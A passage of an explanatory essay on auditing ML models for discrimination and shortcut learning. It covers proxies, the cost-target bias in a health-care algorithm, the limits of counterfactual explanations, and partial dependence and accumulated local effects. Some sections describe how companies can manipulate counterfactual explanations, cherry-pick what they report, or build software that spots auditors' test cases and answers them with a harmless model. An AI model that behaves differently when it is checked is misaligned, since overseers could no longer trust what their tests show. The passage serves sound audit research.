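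Changing only an applicant's ethnicity can't change this bank's decision, because ethnicity isn't an input to the model. But region is an input, and it acts as a proxy, a feature that carries information about a protected one such as ethnicity. The bank could delete region, but the model might recover most of it from postcodes. Kusner and Loftus point out in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* (2020) that nearly all data about people carry some bias of this kind, so a developer who tries to remove it by deleting features may have little data left.

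People also cannot reliably tell which features are harmless. Wachter and colleagues cite an experiment in which relying mainly on features people considered fair made models less accurate and their results slightly more racist.

### Can one change only a person's race?

Some models do use race directly, and they can be tested by changing that one feature. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, argue that it is often unclear what such a test means. In their example, a bank refuses Nora a loan. The statement "If Nora had not been Latina, she would have got the loan" has the same form as one about her income, but it is harder to say what situation it describes, including whether she would have grown up in the same place, gone to the same school and had the same job.

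The answer depends on what race is. Some philosophers hold that races do not exist, so there is nothing to change. Others hold that history and unequal power created racial categories, so a person's race depends on how others have treated her and her family. On this view, it may not be coherent to imagine Nora with a different race and an otherwise identical life. Changing only the race variable fits best with the idea that race is a separate biological trait, which Kasirzadeh and Smart reject as scientifically outdated. They also cite Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, who suggest that detecting discrimination may require diagrams of what makes up a social category instead of what it causes.

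A researcher could try to use a causal model to work out which other facts about Nora would change if her race were different. But Loftus and colleagues, who favour causal models, concede that data can't confirm the equations such a model needs when those equations involve unobserved factors. Kasirzadeh and Smart therefore want developers to state what they take race to be, whom they consulted about it, and which facts about the person they hold fixed.

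Their objection is strong against claims about what would have happened to Nora, but weaker against claims about the bank's software. If the software has a field for race, anyone with access can change the entry, run the software again and see whether the result changes, without needing a theory of race. But this test detects only the use of that field, so it would miss a lower score given because of Nora's neighbourhood.

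### The health-care algorithm that predicted costs

Health systems in the United States run programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to choose patients. Industry estimates suggest that such tools are applied to about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) audited one widely used tool with records from a large academic hospital. The main sample had 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile for its programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

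Unlike most outside auditors, Obermeyer and colleagues had the software's inputs and scores, the quantity it was predicting, and records of the patients' later health. They compared black and white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

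A simulation measured the effect on who got places by replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker black patients just below it, until patients of both groups at the cut-off were equally ill. The share of black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The software did not use race. It predicted each patient's medical costs for the following year as a stand-in for medical need. These predictions were almost equally accurate for black and white patients. At the median score, black patients later cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, black patients cost $1,801 less a year on average. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poverty, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. The software therefore underestimated how ill black patients were,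 even though it predicted their costs accurately. An auditor who only compared predicted costs with actual costs for each group would have found almost nothing wrong.

The fault lay in the target variable, the quantity that the developers told the software to predict. A counterfactual wouldn't have revealed this, because counterfactuals change a model's inputs and the target is not an input. For example, a black patient just below the cut-off might have been told that she would have qualified with $3,000 more in medical bills the previous year. That could be true, but a model with a better target might have produced the same explanation, because past bills also help to predict illness.

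Obermeyer and colleagues confirmed this by training three new models in the same way on different targets, again without race as an input. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total costs, 21.0% when it predicted the costs of emergencies and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. The last figure is still far below 46.5%, partly because the simulation used illnesses that the hospital recorded after the predictions were made.

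The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and measured 48,772 more active chronic conditions among black patients than among white patients with the same scores. After it and the researchers replaced the target with an index of both health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. Doctors had corrected much less of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of the people enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that chose at random among patients with similar scores.

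### What counterfactuals can still show

A counterfactual can be good evidence of direct discrimination against one person, as it was for Kenji, the job applicant who would have been hired if he were white. Wachter and colleagues add that such evidence doesn't prove the treatment was illegal, because the law may allow a justification.

Counterfactuals can also save an auditor work when the model is simple. *XAudit* (Yadav, 2022) studied how to check whether a model is sensitive to a particular feature and found counterfactuals extremely helpful for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and apply a threshold. For a classifier with weights $w$, the nearest point on the boundary, measured in a straight line, lies in the direction of $w$. One exact counterfactual therefore reveals the relative size of every weight, including a weight on race, though this is not guaranteed when the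 boundary is curved.

An auditor with many counterfactuals can compare how much refused people in different groups would need to change to be approved. The auditor measures each refused person's distance to their counterfactual, then averages the distances within each group. Suppose everyone in the lowest income band earns £30,000 and everyone in the middle band earns £50,000. Refused people in North need another £15,000 each. In South, 40 people need another £30,000 and 30 need another £10,000, an average of about £21,400. Comparing the averages shows that South is at a disadvantage, which no single letter shows.

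The average recourse cost can also make the worse-treated group look better off. If each region had 10 people on £30,000 and 60 on £50,000, the average would still be £15,000 in North but only about £12,900 in South. South would look better off because the bank refuses so many people there who are close to its threshold. An auditor should therefore compare selection rates as well as recourse costs.

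### Counterfactuals that hide unequal treatment

These comparisons also assume that the search finds the nearest counterfactual. Common methods start from the person's data and can stop at a counterfactual that is further away than necessary. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) showed in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* how a company could exploit this. They trained neural networks for which the search, when it started from people's real data, found that two groups needed equally large changes to get a better decision. If the company first altered the favoured group's data slightly, in one illustration by adding half a year to a man's age, the search found much smaller changes for that group.

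Slack and colleagues trained the network in two stages. They first adjusted the network and the small change to the data together, so that predictions stayed accurate and the changed data scored well. They then kept the small change fixed and trained the network to make it look to an auditor as if the groups would have to alter equally much to get a favourable decision, while reducing how much the favoured group would have to alter when the small change was added to their data.

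They tested four search methods on data about American communities, where the favourable prediction was a low risk of violent crime and the protected group was communities with a black majority. The costs are distances:

| Search method | Black-majority communities | Other communities | Other communities, after the small change | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 35.68 | 35.31 | 1.76 | 20.1 times |
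| A variant that changes fewer features | 54.16 | 52.05 | 22.59 | 2.3 times |
| Prototypes | 22.35 | 22.65 | 8.50 | 2.6 times |
| DiCE | 49.62 | 42.63 | 9.57 | 4.5 times |

An auditor who used the first method would see almost equal costs. The manipulated network was right 80.9% of the time, compared with 81.2% for an ordinary one, so its accuracy wouldn't arouse suspicion either.

Adding random noise to the starting point was the most effective change to the search, and it cut the reduction from 20-fold to 1.2-fold. Smaller networks and searches over fewer features also made the manipulation harder. An exact search should defeat it, because the counterfactual that requires smaller changes is also valid for the person's real data. Exact methods exist for models made of decision trees, but Slack and colleagues attacked neural networks.

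A company can also leave the model unchanged and choose which counterfactuals to show. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) simulates a company that never reports a counterfactual involving sex, relationship or marital status. The company generates ten counterfactuals per person and claims to report the best one. When it claimed to choose the closest, an auditor who reran its code could see that it often hadn't. When it claimed to choose the one with the fewest changes, the auditor could detect cheating in none of the first ten cases and only 8 of the first 100.

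Random variation between searches also makes cherry-picking harder to detect. Hinns and colleagues compared restricted and unrestricted searches 100 times with different random settings. In 25 comparisons, the restricted search changed fewer features on average, so it looked better than the unrestricted one. They conclude that standard, reproducible procedures would do more good than trying to detect cherry-picking afterwards.

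Other explanation methods have similar weaknesses. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, describes an attack on LIME in which the software detects an auditor's artificial test cases and uses a harmless model to answer them. It also reports a proof that companies can make an unfair model look fair, even when its predictions are public, if auditors rely on post-hoc explanations instead of inspecting the model.

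### What auditors need to see

An auditor who can count decisions doesn't have to trust the company's explanations, but companies rarely share the data this requires. At minimum, the auditor needs a table of decisions and outcomes for each group. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) reports that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had only such tables when it investigated a fraud-detection algorithm for childcare benefits in 2021. Its analysis still served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government.

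Zaccour and colleagues simulated audits of models that predicted reoffending and public health insurance, to find out which restrictions on data mislead auditors. Tables with random noise added for privacy usually gave reliable results if they covered more than 5,000 people, but small samples of individual records did not. When the true gap in selection rates was 7 percentage points, more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people and about 25% of samples of 500 identified the wrong group as disadvantaged. A gap as large as the one between North and South would show up in a much smaller sample.

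Synthetic data, which software generates to resemble real records, performed worst. It consistently understated real disparities, and one generator made every model look fair. Removing a single important feature could also mislead an auditor who had to run the model on the remaining data. Auditors also need to know people's protected characteristics, because earlier research found that guessing them from other data is unreliable. A bank that never records ethnicity may therefore make itself harder to audit without making its decisions fairer.

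An auditor who is allowed to query the model still needs to know who applies. *P2NIA* (2025) shows that auditors without this knowledge get biased estimates. For example, if an auditor tested Rule C on invented applicants with incomes spread evenly from nothing to £100,000, the rule would approve 55% of those in North and 40% of those in South. The gap would appear to be 15 percentage points, but among the real applicants it is 30.

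A company might also change its model after the audit. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much room this leaves if the company must keep its decisions the same only for the people the auditor checked. Let $N$ be the number of decisions it could reverse to widen the gap between groups, $B$ the number of people the auditor can check, and $s_{\max}$ the size of the larger group. However well the auditor chooses those people, the company can widen the gap by at least

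$$\frac{N-B}{s_{\max}}$$

whenever $N$ is greater than $B$. Suppose the bank shows the auditor Rule A, which approves 60 people in each region. It could widen the gap by approving the 40 people refused in North and refusing the 60 approved in South, so $N$ is 100. If the auditor checks 50 people, the bank can still create a gap of 50 percentage points.

This is a worst case, in which the bank knows whom the auditor checked and can treat everyone else however it likes. In experiments with ordinary types of model, Verma and colleagues found less room for manipulation than the formula allows, although larger audits never eliminated it. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) also describes audits that can withstand advanced manipulation as an open problem. But the formula covers a single audit of a fixed set of people. A regulator with continuing access could draw a new sample each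 month from the bank's actual decisions, and the bank could not know in advance which applicants would be in it.

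## When do developers and safety assessors need to know what a model has learned?

The engineers who build a model, and the assessors who decide whether a bank or hospital may start using it, have to judge it before it is in use. Unlike a regulator who samples a bank's decisions every month, they can't yet see how the model treats the people who apply. They usually know how often it was right about past cases, but they also need to know whether it will behave well on inputs that nobody has tried.

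### Right answers for the wrong reason

Developers normally set aside part of their data, train the model on the rest, and count how many of the held-out cases it gets right. This count predicts future performance only if future cases resemble the ones in that data. Let $P(X,Y)$ describe how often each combination of inputs $X$ and correct answer $Y$ occurs in the training data, and let $Q(X,Y)$ describe how often each occurs once the model is in use. Distribution shift is any difference between $P$ and $Q$. The inputs may change, as when a hospital buys new scanners. The link between inputs and answers may also change, as when a recession makes people earning £45,000 default more often.

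Shift is especially dangerous for a model that relies on a spurious correlation, a cue that tracks the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. Researchers also call such a cue a shortcut, and a model that depends on one a Clever Hans predictor. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was a horse that seemed to understand human language but was reading his questioners' faces, and he failed when he couldn't see them. Held-out cases rarely expose a shortcut, because they usually come from the same source as the training data and contain the same cue.

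A counterfactual for a known case can miss part of what a model has learned. Suppose a model reports pneumonia if an X-ray shows either a cloudy patch in the lung or a metal token that staff at one hospital place beside the patient. An assessor picks an X-ray with a patch and no token. The counterfactual is that the model would not have reported pneumonia without the patch. This is true and medically sensible, but it doesn't reveal that the model also responds to the token. An X-ray with a token and healthy lungs would reveal the problem, but if nearly everyone at that hospital has pneumonia, the assessor may not have one. Other changes in the data are even harder to anticipate with counterfactuals, because a counterfactual describes a point close to a known case, and a new scanner may produce images unlike any known case.

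### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large medical project from the mid-1990s. Researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset their AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted features. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The researchers nevertheless decided that neural networks were too risky to try on patients.

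The warning came from a less accurate method that produced readable if-then rules. According to one rule, patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. The pattern was real because doctors usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate below the average. A hospital that followed the rule and sent these patients home would have denied them the care that was keeping them alive.

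The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma feature, but they didn't know what else might need correcting. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received aggressive treatment and so appear to be at low risk. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but anyone could see and change the weight on asthma.

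Caruana and colleagues later trained an additive model on about 70% of the records of 14,199 of the project's patients and tested it on the rest. An additive model adds up a separate readable curve for each feature and a few for pairs of features. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. The neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same data, so the readable model was nearly as accurate as they were. The asthma pattern appeared again, and chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk. The researchers suspected that early or aggressive care was again the reason.

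A counterfactual could have exposed the asthma rule by showing a doctor that a high-risk patient would have counted as low-risk with asthma. The doctor would surely have objected. But this could happen only if the patient was close enough to the threshold for asthma alone to change the result, and if the search picked asthma over a slightly different blood test. Software that looks only for changes people can make would never suggest acquiring asthma. Even a doctor who found the asthma rule this way would not learn how the model treats chest pain.

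### The tag in the horse photographs

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared a deep neural network with an older type of image classifier, called a Fisher vector classifier, on a public collection of 9,963 photographs from 2007. Both were very good at recognising horses.

The researchers used a method called layer-wise relevance propagation, which takes the model's score for an image and passes it back layer by layer, dividing it among the parts that contributed. Each pixel $p$ ends up with a share $R_p$, and the shares add up to the score:

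$$\sum_p R_p=f(x).$$

Colouring each pixel by its share produces a heatmap. The neural network's heatmap was brightest on the horse and rider, but the older classifier's was brightest in the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag naming their source. Nobody had noticed that these tags appeared mainly on pictures of horses.

To confirm the finding, they cut the tag out of horse photographs. The older classifier became much less confident, while the neural network's decision hardly changed. When they pasted a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the older classifier switched from "car" to "horse".

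Both edits are counterfactuals, and they are better evidence than the heatmap because they test what the classifier does when the tag changes. But the researchers knew what to cut only because the heatmap had drawn their attention to the corner. A counterfactual search might have found the tag without the heatmap. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe a search on a classifier meant to detect smiles that left the person's mouth unchanged and made a watermark bolder. They also explain that a careless search can flip an image classifier's decision with changes that look like faint noise, from which people learn nothing. Cutting out the tag was also impossible for the four-fifths of horse photographs that had none.

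Inspecting heatmaps one at a time has the same weakness, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also grouped them automatically by similarity. The horse heatmaps fell into four groups. One centred on horses and riders, one on hurdles and other riding scenery, and two on the tag, one for upright pictures and one for wide ones. The grouping also revealed that the neural network recognised aeroplanes partly by the plain blue padding that software had added to make the pictures square. The researchers had missed this shortcut when they went through heatmaps for all 20 categories by hand.

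### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

A neural network trained to detect disease in chest X-rays can learn to recognize the hospital instead, for example from the metal token that technicians place in the image. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) reports on networks trained on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. A network trained on both had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

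About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from the NIH. Simply ranking patients by hospital, without looking at their lungs, gave an AUC of 0.861. To find out whether the networks exploited this difference, the researchers built five training sets of 20,000 patients. Overall, 5% of patients had pneumonia in each set, but the split between the two sources varied:

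| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC on new X-rays from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more useful the hospital was as a cue, the better the network did at the hospitals it was trained on and the worse it did in Indiana. An assessor who saw only the third column would have approved the network that did worst in Indiana.

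Testing at another hospital exposed this failure, which would have been hard to find from explanations. Heatmaps highlighted the metal token, but when the researchers divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, any one of about 36 regions, on average, was enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. Traces of the hospital were spread across most of the image, perhaps because of its scanners or the way it compressed images. A search for the smallest change would not have isolated a single feature, and removing the token would have left most of the cue in place.

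Two years later, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found similar faults in networks built like the COVID-19 detectors of the time. Developers had often taken all the positive X-rays from one source and all the negative ones from another. DeGrave and colleagues' networks lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospitals. This time, counterfactual images helped to explain why. To make them, a second network learned to turn COVID-negative X-rays into positive-looking ones, and vice versa. It changed the lungs, as a doctor would expect, but it often changed text markers and the edges of the image too. When the researchers swapped the markers between real X-rays, the detectors' predictions changed far more than when they swapped random patches.

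### Looking for a cue that nobody suspects

These successes may make explanations seem more reliable than they are, because failures to reveal a shortcut rarely become famous. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran a fairer test in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using models in which they had planted faults.

The researchers trained models on X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. In some training sets, they added a cue (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to every image of one class. They then added the cue to other images and measured how often the model switched to that class. They classified a model as spurious if it switched more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every cue.

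Researchers tested three kinds of post-hoc explanation: heatmaps, scores for how much a model depends on a concept chosen by the user, and lists of the training images that most influenced a prediction. When the user knew about a visible cue, such as a tag, and chose images that contained it, heatmaps and concept scores usually showed that the model relied on it. Neither worked well when the cue was a blurred background. Heatmaps also tended to highlight the tag when the model ignored it, so they could raise false alarms.

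To imitate a user who doesn't know the cue, the researchers compared explanations from spurious and normal models on images without it. They concluded that the explanations would not alert anyone, but their results are less decisive. On a scale where 1 means identical, three of the four heatmap methods scored between 0.32 and 0.42 for the tag, which is fairly weak similarity by the researchers' own rule of thumb. The heatmaps did differ, but an engineer has only one model and no normal model to compare it with, and a heatmap of an image without a tag can't point to the tag.

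The experiment with people is more convincing. Two hundred participants, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned a random half about possible spurious cues. These are the median ratings for classifiers that relied on one:

| Explanation shown | Not warned | Warned |
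|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made people more cautious, but only people given both a warning and concept scores rejected the faulty classifiers. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) responded later that year that some post-hoc explanations may detect unknown cues after all. Neither the table nor the measurements cover counterfactual explanations, but they probably have the same difficulty, since a counterfactual explanation of an image without the cue has to add the cue before anyone can see it.

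### Tests from 2026

Recent work has mostly moved from single explanations to large collections of them. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) trained sound classifiers on clips where, for example, applause always came with laughter. Tests on clips without the extra sound confirmed that four of the five classifiers trained this way had learned the shortcut. Recall for the classifier of running water and other liquids, trained on clips with women speaking, fell from 0.85 to 0.58.

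The method silences short segments of each clip to find which ones affect the prediction. Six audio models describe the important segments in words, and a language model looks for descriptions that recur across 30 clips of the same class. The method keeps a description if at least three of the six audio models support it. It named the extra sound for three of the four shortcuts. For the fourth, wind in bird recordings, it produced only "continuous sound". It didn't report a shortcut for the classifier that hadn't learned one.

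Nobody specified which cue the method should look for, so this is progress on the problem Adebayo and colleagues posed. People still have to interpret the results. For an applause classifier trained without laughter, the descriptions included "beep" and "explosion". Bolaños and colleagues traced the beep to music that the method had cut off abruptly, and the explosion to audio models misidentifying applause. An assessor who saw only the descriptions would have to investigate both.

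Delzer and Bender tested the automatic grouping of heatmaps on nine image datasets with strong spurious correlations and couldn't get usable groups on four of them. Some of the others took so much adjustment that they doubted whether someone who didn't already know about the spurious cue could have got usable groups. Ordinary testing did no better at revealing the problem. One classifier for tissue slides was right 99% of the time on held-out data with the same correlation, but only 55% of the time on a balanced test.

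The most effective repair method in the study generates four counterfactuals for each image and asks an expert whether each edited image belongs in the new class. If the classifier now labels a face as smiling but the expert still sees no smile, the edit must have changed an irrelevant cue, and the method adds the edited image to the training data with its correct label. This method gave the best average accuracy across groups on six of the nine datasets, and nobody had to name the cue beforehand. However, the study used a model trained on unbiased data in place of the expert. Developers who had such a model would hardly need to repair theirs, and a human expert would have to judge thousands of images.

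Counterfactuals are most useful once someone has a suspicion. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) trained ten classifiers to detect fluid around the lungs, using training data with an increasingly strong link between fluid and the direction from which the X-ray was taken. They then generated versions of each X-ray as if taken from the other direction. The share of predictions that changed rose from 11% with no link to 47% with the strongest. The problem was not clear from the AUC on real images, which stayed between 0.72 and 0.84.

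A less demanding search of real data can show which cues to suspect. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, examines each candidate cue using examples where the cue is present but the label that usually accompanies it is wrong. If most film reviews that mention a certain director are positive, it checks whether the classifier also tends to call the negative ones positive. Only cues that pass this screening go on to a counterfactual test. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) instead looks for unknown cues inside the model because, it notes, most methods for removing shortcuts assume that someone has already found them.

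### Judging a model by its record

Some philosophers think this effort to explain models is misdirected. Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has always relied on treatments nobody could explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they were right to, because experience and trials showed that it was effective. Plausible explanations, meanwhile, have led doctors to harmful treatments. On this view, a hospital should ask for careful evidence that a model is accurate in the setting where it will be used. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma argued in 2021 that people may trust an opaque system if it comes from a reliable process. Signs of reliability include systematic testing, robustness checks, a history of successful use and expert judgement. Eamon Duede has argued that opacity matters little when scientists use a model to suggest ideas that they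 then check by other means.

The X-ray cases partly support this view. Testing in Indiana revealed a failure that no heatmap could have measured, and the experiments of Adebayo and colleagues suggest that someone who trusts explanations may approve a faulty model. But a model's record is evidence only about conditions like those it came from. The network with an AUC of 0.931 had an excellent record until researchers tested it on patients from a third hospital system.

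More outside testing reduces this risk but does not remove it, because some shortcuts also work at new hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray about as well in new hospitals as in the original ones. If a detector uses such a cue, and the cue happens to be linked to COVID-19 in both places, the shortcut will raise its score on the outside test. The detector will then fail at a later hospital, or in a later year, where the link is absent.

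Testing can also miss rare failures. As with the 1,000 applicants used to check Rule A, if $n$ random trials produce no serious error, the error rate could still be about $3/n$, because $(1-3/n)^n$ is close to 0.05 when $n$ is large. To be 95% confident that a model fails less than once in a million cases, developers would need about three million trials without a failure. Small groups of patients present the same problem even when the required reliability is much lower. Caruana and colleagues' test set had 4,352 patients, of whom about 11% died. If one patient in a thousand had some unusual condition, the set would contain about four of them, and most likely none or one of those would have died. No accuracy figure could show that the model was wrong about that condition, but a readable rule about it might immediately look wrong to a doctor.

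The asthma rule shows only that tests on past records can miss a dangerous rule, although it is often used against London's view. Those tests couldn't expose the rule because asthmatic patients in the held-out data had also received intensive care. A clinical trial could have exposed it, but only by sending some of these patients home to die. The project team was planning a trial, and read the models' rules to decide which model it could safely include. Explanation can't replace a trial, but it can help developers exclude dangerous models before the trial begins. Drug developers similarly study how a compound works in animals before they give it to people.

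### Where testing is enough

For many systems, nobody needs to know what the model has learned. If a post office uses a model to read handwritten addresses, new letters will look like past ones, mistakes will become apparent within days, and a misdirected letter will do little harm. The post office can count errors and switch the model off if they increase. Testing also provides much of the assurance needed where someone checks each output independently, as in Duede's examples from science, provided that the check doesn't rely on the same cue as the model.

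A model that needs no further scrutiny for one purpose may need a great deal for another. *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) describes the unrepaired pneumonia model as a good one for health insurers. An insurer wants to predict how patients will fare under the care they get, and asthmatic patients will go on getting intensive care whatever the insurer predicts. A hospital that uses the model to decide whom to admit changes that care, so it has to find the asthma rule, and any others like it, before using the model. Testing on held-out records won't expose these rules, because they are correct for the patients in those records.

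## How can a model's overall behaviour be described?

A hospital that wants to find every rule like the asthma one needs a description of how its model handles all kinds of patients. Its assessors can summarise the model's outputs for many inputs, or insist on a model simple enough to read.

### Averaging over everyone

Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, describes partial dependence as the most popular summary of this kind. It requires only the model and a set of past cases. Suppose a bank has the records of $n$ applicants. An assessor changes everyone's income to £30,000, leaves the rest of their data alone, runs the model on all of them and averages the results. She then does the same for £31,000, £32,000 and so on. When she sets the first of $d$ features to the value $z$, the average is

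$$\mathrm{PD}_1(z)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(z,\,x_{i,2},\ldots,x_{i,d}),$$

where $x_{i,j}$ is person $i$'s real value for feature $j$. Plotting this for every $z$ gives a curve.

Let $f$ be 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, and suppose half the applicants live in North. Under Rule A, the curve for income jumps from 0 to 1 at £45,000. Under Rule B, it also jumps to 1 at £45,000, but drops back to 0 above £50,000 and returns to 1 at £80,000. Under Rule C, it rises to 0.5 at £45,000 and to 1 at £60,000. The refused applicant's letter was identical under all three rules, so she would learn much more from the curve. She still couldn't learn from it that everyone approved on £50,000 under Rule C lives in North. The assessor could also miss a narrow band of refusals between two of the incomes she tried.

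Averaging can hide a feature completely. Suppose a model's score is $f=x_1x_2$, where $x_2$ is $+1$ for half the people and $-1$ for the other half. When $x_1$ is set to $z$, the average is

$$\tfrac12\,(z\times 1)+\tfrac12\,(z\times(-1))=0.$$

The curve is flat even though raising $x_1$ by one unit raises the score by one unit for half of the people and lowers it by one unit for the rest. An auditor who concluded from the flat curve that the model ignores $x_1$ would be wrong about everyone. Drawing a separate curve for each person would reveal the problem, since half would slope up and half down, though a plot with thousands of curves can be hard to read.

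### People who could not exist

Partial dependence also uses predictions for impossible people. If the assessor sets everyone's age to 20, some of these 20-year-olds will have spent 30 years in their current job. The training data included no such people, so the model's predictions for them are arbitrary, but these predictions count equally towards the average.

Apley tested partial dependence curves on a decision tree with 100 leaves, trained on 200 artificial data points whose two features were almost equal. The outcome to predict was $x_1+x_2^2$. The curves were far from the true effects because they relied on the tree's predictions for combinations absent from the data, such as a low $x_1$ with a high $x_2$.

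One could instead average the model's predictions only for people who are really about 20. This avoids impossible combinations of age and years in the job, but people of 20 also have few years in their job, so the average reflects the effects of both features.

Apley's solution, accumulated local effects, compares each person only with a slightly altered version of themselves. The assessor divides the range of a feature into intervals. For each person in an interval, she runs the model with the feature at the top of the interval and again with it at the bottom, and takes the difference. She averages these differences within each interval, then adds the averages up from the lowest interval to the one containing $z$:

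$$\mathrm{ALE}_1(z)=\sum_{k=1}^{k(z)}\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i\in N_k}\bigl[f(z_k,x_{i,2},\ldots)-f(z_{k-1},x_{i,2},\ldots)\bigr]-c.$$

Here $N_k$ is the group of $n_k$ people in interval $k$, which runs from $z_{k-1}$ to $z_k$, and the constant $c$ makes the curve average zero. If the model is $x_1+x_2^2$, the term $x_2^2$ is the same in both runs and cancels, leaving only the effect of $x_1$. In Apley's experiment, these curves were close to the truth, and they stayed close when he replaced the tree with neural networks and repeated the test 50 times.

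The method also takes little computation, since each feature needs only two runs of the model per person. A partial dependence curve with 50 points needs 50 runs per person. *BRP-GABLE* (2026) uses the method to plot a survival model's predictions and divides each feature into 20 intervals.

Interactions remain a problem for accumulated local effects, which also give a flat line in the example with $x_2=\pm1$ if $x_2$ is unrelated to $x_1$. Apley considers another version of $f=x_1x_2$, in which both features follow a standard bell curve and have correlation $\rho$. Partial dependence is again zero everywhere, but the accumulated local effect is $\rho(x_1^2-1)$, a U-shape if $\rho$ is positive. With $x_2$ fixed, each person's score changes with $x_1$ along a straight line of slope $x_2$, which neither curve shows. Apley doubts that the effect of a single feature means much in such a case,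 and warns against interpreting it without the interaction.

### Splitting a model into parts

Functional decomposition keeps the interactions. It writes the model as an average plus separate contributions from each feature, each pair of features, and so on:

$$f(x)=f_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{j<l}f_{jl}(x_j,x_l)+\cdots$$

The contribution of a single feature is called its main effect. The contribution of a pair is what is left after subtracting the average and the two main effects. Suppose $f=x_1x_2$, where $x_2$ is $1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, independently of $x_1$. Then the average and the main effect of $x_1$ are both zero. If $x_1$ also averages zero, the main effect of $x_2$ is zero too, and the pair's contribution is the whole model.

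Rule C is a more interesting case. Take the 200 applicants from the discrimination example, where the bank approves 60% of people in North and 30% in South, or 45% overall. The decomposition then looks like this:

| Applicant | Average | Region | Income | Region and income together | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North, £30,000 | 0.45 | +0.15 | −0.45 | −0.15 | 0 |
| South, £30,000 | 0.45 | −0.15 | −0.45 | +0.15 | 0 |
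| North, £50,000 | 0.45 | +0.15 | +0.05 | +0.35 | 1 |
| South, £50,000 | 0.45 | −0.15 | +0.05 | −0.35 | 0 |
| North, £70,000 | 0.45 | +0.15 | +0.55 | −0.15 | 1 |
| South, £70,000 | 0.45 | −0.15 | +0.55 | +0.15 | 1 |

Region changes the decision only for people on £50,000. The main effects give everyone in South the same penalty, but the pair term cancels it for people on £30,000 and £70,000 and makes it much larger for people on £50,000. Someone who saw only the main effects would therefore think that living in South counts equally against everyone there.

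The split is this clean because incomes are the same in both regions. When features are correlated, different methods divide the same model differently, as they did with $x_1x_2$. The number of terms also grows fast, and a model with 20 features has 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible groups of three. Apley doesn't expect people to plot groups of three or more very often, because they are hard to interpret and usually matter less.

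### What an average of Shapley values can prove

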